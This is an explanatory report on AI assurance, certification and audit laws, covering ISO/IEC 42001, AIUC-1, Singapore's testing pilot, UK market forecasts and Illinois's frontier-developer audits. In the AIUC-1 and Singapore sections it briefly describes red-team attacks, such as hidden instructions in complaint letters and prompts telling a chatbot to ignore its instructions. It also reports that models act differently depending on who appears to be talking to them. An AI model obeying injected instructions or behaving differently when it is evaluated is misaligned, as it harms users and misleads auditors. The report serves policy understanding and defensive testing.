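| Written assessment | Every year, including discrimination risks | None | Before first use, then at least every three years |
| What the applicant receives | A notice, and the main reasons for a rejection | A notice, and an explanation within 30 days of a rejection | A notice before use, and information on request |
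| What the regulator can see | The assessment, on demand | No assessment exists | A summary, and the report on demand |
| Independent check of the assessment | None | Not applicable | None |

The notice and access rights in the California column apply from 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, notes that people in California can ask about a tool or opt out of it regardless of the outcome, while Colorado's correction and review rights apply only after an adverse decision. Neither state gives the applicant a right to read a risk assessment.

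In California, a landlord that was already using the tool before 2026 has until the end of 2027 to assess it. By April 2028, the agency will receive the first summaries, in which businesses state how many assessments they have done. It will have to ask for the reports to find out whether the assessments are any good.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government requires its own departments to do similar assessments and publishes the results. Under the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses an automated system to make or support certain administrative decisions. The assessment is a questionnaire on topics such as the system's design, its data and the effects of its decisions. Answers that indicate more risk add points to the score, and a department that takes enough precautions can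 reduce its score by 15%.

The score places the system at one of four impact levels, with stricter requirements at higher levels. Above the lowest level, the department must obtain a peer review, though the reviewer may be an expert from elsewhere in government. At the top two levels, a human must also make the final decision.

This leaves less room for a vague conclusion than California's weighing of risks and benefits, and outsiders can read the answers and dispute them. However, the department answers the questions itself, so if it underestimates the harm its system could do, the system may also receive less scrutiny.

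## Voluntary AI certification and the market for assurance

Companies sometimes pay for outside checks that no law requires. A vendor whose customers cannot inspect its AI may win more sales with a respected certificate, as cloud companies do with a SOC 2 report. Several organisations now offer certificates for AI, and the UK government hopes this will become a large industry without a general law requiring certification.

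Suppose a software company sells electricity suppliers an AI agent, a system that can take actions as well as answer questions. The agent chats with household customers, looks up their bills and can refund up to £50 without staff approval. A supplier considering the agent wants to know whether it will quote the wrong tariff, show one customer's bill to another or refund people who aren't owed money.

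### ISO/IEC 42001

The software company could seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001. The IEC (2023), which co-publishes the standard, presents it as a structured way to manage the risks and opportunities of AI. The standard applies to a company's management system, and certification works as it does for ISO/IEC 27001, with an audit every year.

For the electricity agent, the auditor would first read the company's AI policy, its risk assessment and its account of how the agent could affect people, then check whether staff follow these documents. If the policy says that an engineer must test and approve every change to the agent's instructions, the auditor might pick 15 of the past year's 80 changes and ask for the test records. *What Is ISO/IEC 42001?*, by the audit firm Sensiba, lists ethics, security, documentation and performance among the areas that an audit examines. But an auditor can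 review how the company measures performance without testing the agent's answers to questions about bills.

The certificate would therefore show the electricity supplier that the vendor manages AI risks in an orderly way, but it would not give an error rate. Genesys, which sells customer-service software, makes the similarly modest claim in its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* that certification demonstrates the application of the standard's principles and controls. The supplier should also check that the certificate's scope includes the agent.

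A companion standard sets rules for certifiers. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), a summary from a standards retailer, these include rules on how to calculate the length of an audit and when to suspend or withdraw a certificate. The rules on audit length could prevent the competition on speed that has damaged SOC 2, as long as customers insist on certifiers that follow them.

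Accreditation is the easiest way for customers to distinguish between certifiers, and it has progressed since UKAS's pilot in 2025. The certification company BSI now says in its *ISO/IEC 42001* that it is the first body UKAS has accredited to certify companies against the standard. *ISO 42001 explained*, from the certifier DQS, notes that the number of certified organisations is still growing and that accreditation arrangements are still being developed.

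### The Cloud Security Alliance's controls matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, runs a public registry called STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk), where cloud companies post evidence of their security. According to The Art of Service's *CSA STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance, and Risk)*, the cloud programme has three levels: self-assessment, a third-party audit based on SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001, and continuous monitoring.

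The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) builds its STAR for AI programme on a list of control objectives, which state what a control should achieve. The first version, CSA's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025), had 243 objectives in 18 domains. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) reports that version 1.1 has 247 and comes with materials for assessments and audits.

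Many of the domains, such as access management, would be familiar to a cloud auditor. Others are specific to AI. The Cloud Security Alliance highlights one of these, model security, which has 13 controls against threats such as model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model or its training data.

An auditor who used the matrix on the electricity agent might check who can alter the model, how the software company keeps customers' data separate and what it knows about its suppliers. The company probably rents its language model from an AI developer, and the electricity supplier connects the agent to its own billing system. If a bill reaches the wrong customer, any of the three could be at fault. CSA's guidelines for the matrix therefore give separate advice for different roles.

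The matrix's 247 objectives can describe a vendor's controls in great detail, but that detail doesn't make the assessment independent. If the vendor completes the matrix itself, the electricity supplier gets a long first-party assessment. If an auditor examines the controls, the supplier learns whether they exist and operate, but still has to find out how the agent behaves.

### AIUC-1: tests and insurance for AI agents

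AIUC-1 comes closer to answering that. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, wrote this standard for AI agents and sells insurance for agents that meet it. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's Rune Kvist, reports that the standard has 50 requirements and is modelled on SOC 2 and Moody's credit ratings. Fin, which sells a customer-service agent, says in its glossary entry *AIUC-1 Certification* that the requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

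Sensiba explains that the vendor and an accredited auditor start by agreeing which agent to assess and going through its architecture. Testers then try to make the agent leak data, produce harmful output or misuse the software it controls. Lastly, the auditor uses all the evidence to decide whether the vendor meets the standard.

Testers of the electricity agent might pose as a landlord who wants to see a tenant's bill, hide an instruction in a complaint letter, or claim the same refund three times in different words. The auditor might separately check that the payment software enforces the £50 limit, so that no message to the agent can change it.

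*ElevenLabs introduces AI agent insurance for enterprise voice AI deployment* says certification requires more than 5,000 simulated attacks. If an agent passed 5,000 tests without a failure, the formula for clean SOC 2 samples would give an upper bound of about 0.06% on its failure rate, or 60 conversations in 100,000. But the formula assumes a random sample of real conversations, and testers choose their attacks. The agent could resist all 5,000 and still misread the bills of customers with two electricity meters if nobody tested that.

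Certified agents also face new adversarial tests every quarter, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. These tests are much more frequent than the annual ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but a vendor may change an agent's instructions every week. *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant*, by the testing firm Resaro, found that the same language model could pass or fail tests for hallucinations (false statements) depending on the structure of its prompt and the subject matter. An edit made in the week after a test could therefore introduce errors that last until the next test.

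Insurance is the most unusual part of the scheme. In February 2026, AIUC issued a policy to ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, and called it the world's first for an AI agent. TBPN Digest reports that the policy covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations, and that traditional insurers back it. Kvist argued for this model in Fortune (2025) by saying that insurers helped to create product testing for electrical appliances and cars: "It’s not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it’s independent bodies."

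An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a financial reason to want hard tests, while an auditor paid by the vendor may not. But AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. If other insurers pay most of the claims, AIUC could profit from certifying more agents, and it would be up to those insurers to notice if the tests became too easy. The vendor also chooses the auditor who collects the rest of the evidence, as with SOC 2. And insurers care only about losses that lead to claims, so if the electricity agent overcharges thousands of people by £2 each, perhaps nobody will claim and the insurer will have no reason to care.

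The voluntary schemes are starting to connect. A company on CSA's registry can add an AIUC-1 trustmark to its listing, and BSI offers certification under AIUC-1 as well as ISO/IEC 42001. This makes certificates easier to find, but the electricity supplier would still need to match each one to its own questions.

| What the electricity supplier wants to know | Most useful evidence | Why the supplier could still be caught out |
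|---|---|---|
| Does the vendor review changes to the agent? | An ISO/IEC 42001 audit that samples the records | Reviewers may approve bad changes |
| Does the vendor protect the model and customers' data? | An audit against CSA's matrix | Another company in the chain may cause the leak |
| Can an attacker get a refund or someone else's bill? | AIUC-1's quarterly tests | The agent may change between tests |
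| Does the agent quote the right tariff? | Tests that use the supplier's own tariffs and customer questions | A general certificate may not include them |
| Is £50 a sensible limit for refunds? | The supplier's own estimate of likely losses | No certificate can settle this |

### What testers found in Singapore

Singapore has tried this more specific kind of testing. In February 2025, its government's technology regulator and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that the regulator owns, began matching companies that use generative AI with specialist testers. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers 16 testing firms and 17 applications, including a hospital tool that summarises medical reports, an airport chatbot and a coding assistant. Each tester had to come from outside the company that built or used the application, and had to test the whole application, not just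 the language model inside it.

Inaccuracy was the most common concern, and companies prioritized it for 15 of the 17 applications. Standard benchmarks were little help, because public questions cannot test whether a chatbot has correctly read one company's internal documents. Most testers had to create new data. Some used old records, while others had a language model invent realistic questions or unusual cases. For MIND Interview, a tool that screens job candidates, the tester calculated impact ratios by sex and race, the same measure New York City requires.

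One of the 17 applications was very similar to the electricity agent. Fourtitude, a Malaysian company, had built a chatbot to answer customers' questions about things like opening accounts and paying bills. The company worried that a language model trained overseas might offend Malaysian religious, racial or cultural sensitivities. AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) describes how Fourtitude gave the testing firm AIDX 68 sample prompts on sensitive topics. AIDX rewrote each prompt using ten attack methods, such as telling the chatbot to ignore its instructions, producing 680 adversarial tests. A program scored the answers, and human experts reviewed only the riskiest.

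The exercise took about three weeks. Testing took only a few days, and most of the rest was spent connecting the systems, discussing the results and writing the report. AIDX found it hard to define success, because a chatbot that refuses every question about religion is safe but not very useful. The attack success rate was also hard to interpret by itself, so AIDX ran the same tests on the underlying language model for comparison.

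Fourtitude had also named accuracy as a priority, but the pilot did not test it. A buyer told only that the chatbot had survived 680 attacks might not realise that nobody had checked whether it answered billing questions correctly. At Changi Airport, Guardrails AI tested the chatbot for hallucinations but PRISM Eval did not test its factual accuracy, so buyers would have needed both firms' results.

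The pilot cannot show how reliable the 17 applications were, because the organisers did not ask for the test results, and the published results for Fourtitude's chatbot are disguised. It does show that testing depends heavily on people who know the business. Most testers used language models to judge the answers, since humans cannot read thousands of them, but they still needed experts to design the tests and check the judgments. The need for experts makes it expensive to turn testing into a standard product that one auditor can sell to hundreds of companies.

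Singapore's successor scheme had supported tests of only 30 applications by mid-2026, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reports that the foundation also planned to start accrediting private testing firms in the third quarter of that year. Accreditation would help buyers choose a competent tester, but they would still have to decide what to test.

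### The UK's plan for an assurance profession

The UK has also focused on the assessors. In its September 2025 roadmap, the government acknowledged that the quality of AI assurance on sale is unclear. It cited a World Privacy Forum finding that 38% of the AI governance tools the Forum reviewed may use measures that could cause harm. The government considered three ways to improve quality: certifying or registering individual assessors, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting whole firms.

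The government chose to start by certifying individual professionals. Certifying assessment methods could make bias audits more consistent, but the government feared that it would imply agreement on best practice where none exists and make certified methods harder to improve. Accrediting firms would require standards that are still scarce. But even a well-qualified assessor can do little if the client withholds the model or the data, which assurance firms told the government happens often.

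The roadmap therefore promised to set up a group of experts to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills assessors need and map the information they need from clients. It also promised an £11 million innovation fund, which would open for applications in spring 2026.

The expert group began a one-year term in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body that leads it, lists UKAS, BSI and the Ada Lovelace Institute among the group's members in *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. techUK, the technology trade association that runs the group's industry panel, reported in *One year on* (2026) that the group was working on all three tasks by late September. But the UK still had no agreed set of skills for assessors, no clear career path and no professional body to enforce standards.

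Most of the £11 million innovation fund seems to have gone to one centre. In January 2026 the government announced a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes the centre as part of the fund. Find a Tender (2026), the government's procurement site, records a four-year contract worth £10.5 million before tax. If all of it comes from the fund, about £500,000 would be left for everyone else. In September, techUK was still planning to discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

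Better measurement could be a good use of the money, since AIDX's trouble with its attack success rate shows that a score means little without something to compare it with. But neither the centre nor the code of ethics requires a company to hire an assessor.

### How large the UK market is

Most forecasts of growth in this market go back to one study by the consultancy Frontier Economics for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) counted 524 firms selling AI assurance products or services in the UK.

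| Type of firm | Number |
|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 |
| Diversified firms, which also sell other services | 182 |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 |
| Companies that adopt AI and assure it in-house | 33 |
| Total | 524 |

DSIT defines assurance broadly, including consulting, training and software tools as well as audits and tests. The largest group of sellers is companies that develop AI. The 84 specialised companies contributed about £0.36 billion of the estimated £1.01 billion in gross value added. Gross value added is roughly a firm's sales minus what it pays other firms for goods and services, so these figures are lower than revenue. They don't show how many independent audits were completed.

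Frontier Economics assumed that the market would keep growing at about the same rate as in the previous five years. At about 18% a year from 2024, it would reach £6.53 billion by 2035. The foreword to DSIT's report says that the market could pass this figure "if action is taken". But Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* says that it could reach the figure even if many of today's barriers persist. Because the forecast extends a past trend, it is weak evidence that government action would cause the growth.

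To reach the roadmap's much higher forecast of £18.8 billion, the market would have to grow by about 30% a year. The whole UK AI sector added £11.8 billion in 2024, according to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*. Assurance was worth about 9% as much, although the two studies may define their sectors differently. If that ratio stayed the same, assurance would reach £18.8 billion when the AI sector reached about £220 billion. The forecast therefore depends mainly on how fast companies adopt AI, but assurance could grow more slowly than AI if buyers decide to trust their vendors.

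### Checking the forecasts

There is some evidence that the market has grown. DSIT found 84 specialised companies, compared with 17 in an earlier government study, although part of the increase may come from a more thorough search. Newer figures are harder to find. In September 2026, techUK called the market fast-growing but still quoted the 2024 estimate of its size.

Evidence about demand for assurance is mixed. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) says that investors ask for assurance evidence before they invest, that insurers consider it when they set cover, and that purchasing departments are starting to write AI governance into contracts. This last change could matter a lot, because contracts made SOC 2 common. But *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* (2026), a guest article published on techUK's site three months earlier, said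 that several factors limited both the supply of assurance and the demand for it in that sector.

Foreign laws also create some of the demand in Britain. DSIT cites research by UK regulators suggesting that more customers were buying assurance with the EU's AI Act and New York City's bias-audit law in mind. If so, the EU's decision to postpone its high-risk rules may slow the voluntary market too.

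Most of those who predict rapid growth in the assurance market would gain from it. AIUC sells certificates and insurance, BSI sells certification under two of the schemes, and techUK represents companies that build and sell assurance tools. The UK government wants a new export industry and has commissioned research on how to develop one. They may still be right, and they know the market better than most outsiders.

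## Illinois: the first required audits of frontier AI developers

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Governor JB Pritzker signed the requirement into law on 6 July 2026 as part of SB 315. From 2028, these companies will need an outside audit every year.

### The template from California and New York

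SB 315 builds on California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Both laws require large developers to report serious safety incidents and to publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Neither requires an audit. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes New York for leaving the use of outside assessors almost entirely to the developer.

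*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is supposed to produce the missing evidence. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims.

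*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first outlined this "trust but verify" approach to frontier AI and warned that "transparency alone is insufficient," giving the tobacco industry as its example. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes this warning and argues that, without third-party verification, California may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. A regulator who has only the published framework can't tell whether engineers follow it, unless an employee speaks up or something goes badly wrong.

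New York's legislature passed an audit requirement in its first version of the RAISE Act. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the requirement disappeared during months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence. Illinois kept its requirement, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it targets. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that amendments shaped by Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others moved the effective deadline from 2027 to 2028.

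### Which companies need an audit

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has two thresholds. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers need a framework and an audit. A start-up that trains a frontier model but has annual revenues of $200 million must still publish basic facts about the model and report critical safety incidents.

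The framework has to address catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

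The company's framework must describe how it approaches ten topics, including how it decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it reviews those safeguards before release, how it uses third parties, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company must also "implement" and "comply with" the framework, which makes previously voluntary promises legally binding.

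### Choosing the auditor

The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until 2029.

The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in outside specialists. Illinois does not license or register auditors.

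*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, compares these auditors to financial auditors, who stake their reputation when they sign. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts and collapsed after the fraud came out. Reputation may restrain AI auditors less. Few companies are likely to meet both thresholds, so an auditor that loses one client may struggle to replace it. Outsiders will also find it hard to spot a bad audit if they see only a redacted report.

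The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. However, it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions make sense for instructions that could help someone build a weapon, but they could also leave an auditor unable to document the basis for a conclusion.

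The act's access clause mentions materials but not interviews. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors primarily need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless as none. An Illinois auditor could argue that a competent audit requires interviews, but would have to rely on the general reference to auditing standards.

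### What the auditor reports

The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the act, which contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports for new models, and false statements. Whistleblower protections and the deadlines for reporting incidents to the state are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit more broadly than the statute does, as covering the act's obligations in general.

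The auditor must state whether the company has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The report must also explain the audit's methods, list the people who worked on it, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature.

The act does not define "substantially complied" or "material". It also does not say whether audits must provide limited or reasonable assurance, so one auditor might spend three weeks on an audit and another six months, and both could state their conclusions in the same words.

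Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, which have no right to the unredacted report. The company makes the redactions itself, but they must be necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify them as far as it safely can.

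The attorney general can sue a company that skips the audit, publishes a false statement or fails to follow its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company required to have an audit, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of annual revenue for breaches of its high-risk rules.

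### A biological-risk test run a week late

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that before releasing any new model, it will test whether the model can give expert-level help to someone making a biological weapon and have a senior safety officer review the result. The company releases a model on 3 March 2028. The auditor compares the release record with the test log and finds that engineers ran the test on 10 March and that the model passed.

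The company broke its framework by releasing the model to the public a week before completing the biological risk test it had promised, even though the test found nothing dangerous. The auditor first has to decide whether this deviation is material. People read the report to find out whether the company tests its models before releasing them, so under the accountants' definition of materiality, the auditor would struggle to justify leaving out the late test.

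The auditor must then describe the deviation and the company's reasons for it, for example that the testing team was short-staffed and a manager decided not to delay the launch. The auditor also has to assess the controls that failed. If the release software let engineers publish a model without a completed test, the auditor might recommend changing the software. The fault is more serious if the manager ignored an objection from the safety officer, because the act specifically requires an assessment of whether senior safety staff have real authority.

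The company also published a transparency report with the model. The report was due on or before the release date and had to summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The company could not have had a result for the biological test on 3 March. If it left the test out, the auditor has to consider whether the report was incomplete. If it wrote that the model had passed, it made a false statement, which is a separate violation unless the company made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

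The auditor could still conclude that the company substantially complied. If the company released twelve models that year and tested eleven on time, the act would allow one auditor to give a favorable conclusion and list the late test as a deviation, much as a SOC 2 auditor can list exceptions under an unqualified opinion. It would also allow another auditor to decide that missing a test for biological weapons outweighs the eleven tests done on time.

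If the auditor delivers the report on 15 January 2029, the company has until 14 February to publish it. The public would then learn about the late test almost a year after the release. A company may run its tests on time because it expects an audit, but the audit comes too late to stop a release.

### A weak test run on time

Now suppose the company ran the test a week before release, but the test was 20 multiple-choice questions from a biology textbook. A model could fail it and still be dangerous, or pass it by giving harmless textbook answers. The auditor's expert thinks the test is nearly worthless.

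Most of the act's text suggests that the audit covers only compliance. The framework must describe "how the large frontier developer approaches" each topic, but the act sets no minimum standard for tests. The auditor reports on compliance with the section, and any recommendations the act calls for concern the company's "policies and processes for ensuring compliance". The auditor does not have to test the model. If the framework promises only "a test for biological risk", even a weak test would fulfill that promise.

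An auditor has some ways to question the quality of the test. The act defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so an auditor could argue that a sham test assesses nothing and doesn't count. That argument would probably work only in extreme cases. The rule against misleading statements is more promising because it is in the section the auditor has to check. A company that cites the 20 questions as proof that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon may be making a materially misleading claim about catastrophic risk.

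Otherwise, the result depends on the company's own wording:

| Promise in the framework | What the company did | Likely finding |
|---|---|---|
| A biological-risk test before release | Ran a sound test a week after release | Deviation |
| A biological-risk test before release | Ran the weak test a week before release | Compliance |
| A test before release that meets a named standard | Ran the weak test, which falls short of the standard | Deviation |
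| Tests "where appropriate" | Ran no test | Probably compliance, unless the company had no reason for skipping it |

Auditors can therefore catch a company breaking a precise promise more easily than a vague one. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights found that several developers' existing frameworks contain commitments such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor could meaningfully check. A company can also weaken an inconvenient promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Critics could object to the change, but the next auditor would have to check the company against the weaker promise.

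The act does require companies to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards. Those third parties might judge whether the biological test is any good. But the company decides how much outside assessment to promise, and the auditor only checks whether it kept that promise.

### Missing standards and missing auditors

Trade groups objected most to the audit requirement. NetChoice's *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) urged Pritzker to veto the bill or at least remove the audit clause. Ninia Linero of TechNet, another industry group, told a Senate committee that the bill would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to Capitol Wolf. The Center for American Entrepreneurship, whose corporate advisers include Meta and Amazon, predicted "inconsistent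 and even meaningless evaluations" in *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026).

Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier developer, and that even the tests are hard to trust. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce found that models behave differently depending on who appears to be talking to them. The effects were small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers to people who appeared to work for AI companies.

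This would be a grave problem for an auditor who had to certify that a model is safe, but it matters less for one who has to find out whether a test took place before 3 March. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights makes this reply to the critics, calling the required audit "relatively modest". The audit's narrow scope makes it feasible, but also allows the 20-question test to pass.

The reply does not help with vague frameworks, though, because a promise to test "where appropriate" is too loose to meet the accountants' requirements for criteria. NYU Stern suggests that the state's emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

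The Consumer Technology Association told the bill's Senate sponsor that there are too few qualified auditors, which could leave companies unable to comply. *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), a Korea Times opinion article by two founders of an AI assurance company, argues that large accounting firms know how to audit an organisation but have yet to work knowledge of frontier models into their methods. It adds that specialist laboratories understand the models but mostly test them instead of auditing compliance, and that many have research ties to the developers.

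The act bars a "financial interest", a term it doesn't define, so the article's claim that the act forbids such ties is too broad. A laboratory that owns shares in a developer is clearly excluded, but one that has published a joint paper with the developer's staff probably isn't. A laboratory that earns half its income from testing the developer's models would be a hard case.

Supporters answer that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will create demand for people with the right skills. This is more plausible for a small number of developers than for an entire industry. But the EU also gave its member states and assessors time to prepare, and had to postpone its rules when they weren't ready. The Illinois law has no exemption for a company that cannot find an auditor.

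### Legal exposure and federal policy

An honest audit report can also be evidence against the company that paid for it. In the example above, the attorney general would receive a signed account of the late test, and failing to follow the framework is a violation with its own penalty. The act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact. Someone injured through use of the model could try to use the published deviation as evidence that the company was careless.

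An audit must create some legal exposure if it is to change how companies behave, but their lawyers may respond by removing precise promises from frameworks. New York City's bias-audit law had a similar effect, since some employers paid for audits and then declined to post them. Illinois makes it harder to hide a report because a company can face the same penalties for failing to publish one as for breaking its framework. The law does much less to stop companies from writing frameworks that promise little.

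The remaining objection is that states should not regulate frontier AI at all. According to Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws led several states to narrow or reverse theirs, but did not stop those in California, New York and Illinois. Opponents also worry that companies will have to follow 50 different sets of rules. The three states have largely avoided this so far by using similar definitions and duties, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as a de facto national standard.

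Even the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, would have preferred a federal law. "The states shouldn't be doing this," he told NBC News, in an interview the Center for American Entrepreneurship quotes to argue against him. At the signing, Pritzker said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to the Springfield Business Journal.

SB 315 lets the state designate a federal law as a substitute, so that a developer that follows the federal law counts as complying with the Illinois act. The federal law must itself require independent audits at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois. A weaker federal law would release developers from the Illinois audit only if Congress also overrode state law, as a draft bill proposed in June 2026.

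## Licensing the auditors: California's new laws and the federal FRONTIER Act

Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028, but it does not license or register the auditors. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that deal with who may audit AI systems and how auditors must behave, but neither requires a company to hire an auditor. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would license assessors and require the largest AI developers to use them.

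The first California law, SB 813, and the federal bill both rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private assessors that a government has approved to judge the risks of AI systems. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this model and takes no corporate donations, sponsored SB 813 and supports the federal bill.

### What SB 813 does

The final text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs, the application requirements, and the procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its status. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system in operation, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest, and is free of the assessed company's control. The law sets no date for approving the first IVO.

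The company being assessed may pay the IVO "reasonable market rates", but the fee cannot depend on the result. An IVO that writes a harsh report may still lose the client.

Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so the state could approve two IVOs that assess the same chatbot with different tests. To help identify standards, the agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Every IVO must report each year on its methods, funding and governance, but the report does not have to include its findings on any AI system.

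SB 813 expressly does not require developers or deployers to engage an IVO. One reason to do so anyway is that if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

Suppose a patient sues the maker of a medical triage tool that sent her home during a heart attack. The company could cite its audit as evidence of care, and her lawyer could reply that the auditor never checked how the tool performs on women. The court would weigh both arguments. Colorado's 2024 act would have given companies more protection by requiring courts to presume that a compliant deployer had used reasonable care.

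### How the bill shrank

SB 813 was more ambitious earlier in the summer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes a seven-member commission that would have published two tiers of standards. A "minimum compliance standard" would have covered what state law already requires. IVOs would have specialised in applying the second tier, an "advanced safety standard" for systems that substantially exceed the minimum.

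In that version, the commission had to consider whether an IVO could verify that a system's risk was "appropriate" given its purpose, the people it affected and the likely harms. Whether a risk is acceptable is the hardest of the four things an assessor can verify, and the state would have supplied criteria for judging it.

The final law has no commission or tiers. An IVO now needs expertise in assessing risks and choosing the metrics to use, so it could describe a system's risks thoroughly without concluding whether they are acceptable.

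The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also said the bill didn't make clear whether the commission's standards would be advice or would in effect be regulation. The committee's analysis suggested working groups as a partial remedy, and the final bill kept these but dropped the commission. The Senate had passed an earlier version 31 to 7, and it approved the final one 37 to 0. The amendments evidently made the bill easier to support, partly by dropping the state's duty to write safety standards.

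### The register of auditors

Auditors can work without IVO status under SB 813. From 1 January 2029, however, the second law will bar anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the Government Operations Agency, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law. Someone who checks whether a frontier developer follows the safety framework required by SB 53 would have to register. A laboratory that only measures whether the developer's model can help build a weapon probably would not, because it tests the model, not the company's controls. Transparency Coalition, which supported the law, describes the ban too broadly, as covering any AI audit.

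To register, an auditor pays a fee and lists its certifications and the laws it audits under. It also submits its operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The agency publishes this information and issues a registration number. The law doesn't require the agency to test an auditor's competence first, so registration is a much weaker check than a licence. The agency's main powers apply after registration, when it can investigate complaints, remove an auditor after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general.

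The independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. An auditor may not audit its own work or accept an audit where a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its judgment.

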